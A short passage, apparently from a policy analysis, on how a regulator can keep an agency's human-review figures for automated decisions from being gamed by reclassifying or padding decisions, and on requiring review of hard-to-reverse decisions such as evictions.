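The agency and the regulator may also disagree about which decisions are "consequential". If the agency persuades the regulator that 2,000 of the unreviewed decisions are routine renewals and shouldn't count, the figures fall to 72.5 and 82.5 per cent. If it adds 1,000 trivial decisions that its staff review properly, even the auditor's figure falls from 86 to 78 per cent, without any improvement in oversight. The regulator should therefore fix the list of decisions in advance and publish any later change together with the result under the old list.

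The regulator should also look at which decisions get reviewed. An agency could meet the limit by reviewing only its easiest 20 per cent and letting evictions go through without review, so the rule needs a separate requirement that people review every decision that is very hard to reverse. Because the 80 per cent limit is not based on a known tipping point, the regulator should be ready to lower it. If an agency can't work for a fortnight without its program and has no realistic plan to rebuild its staff, it has delegated too much under either coding.
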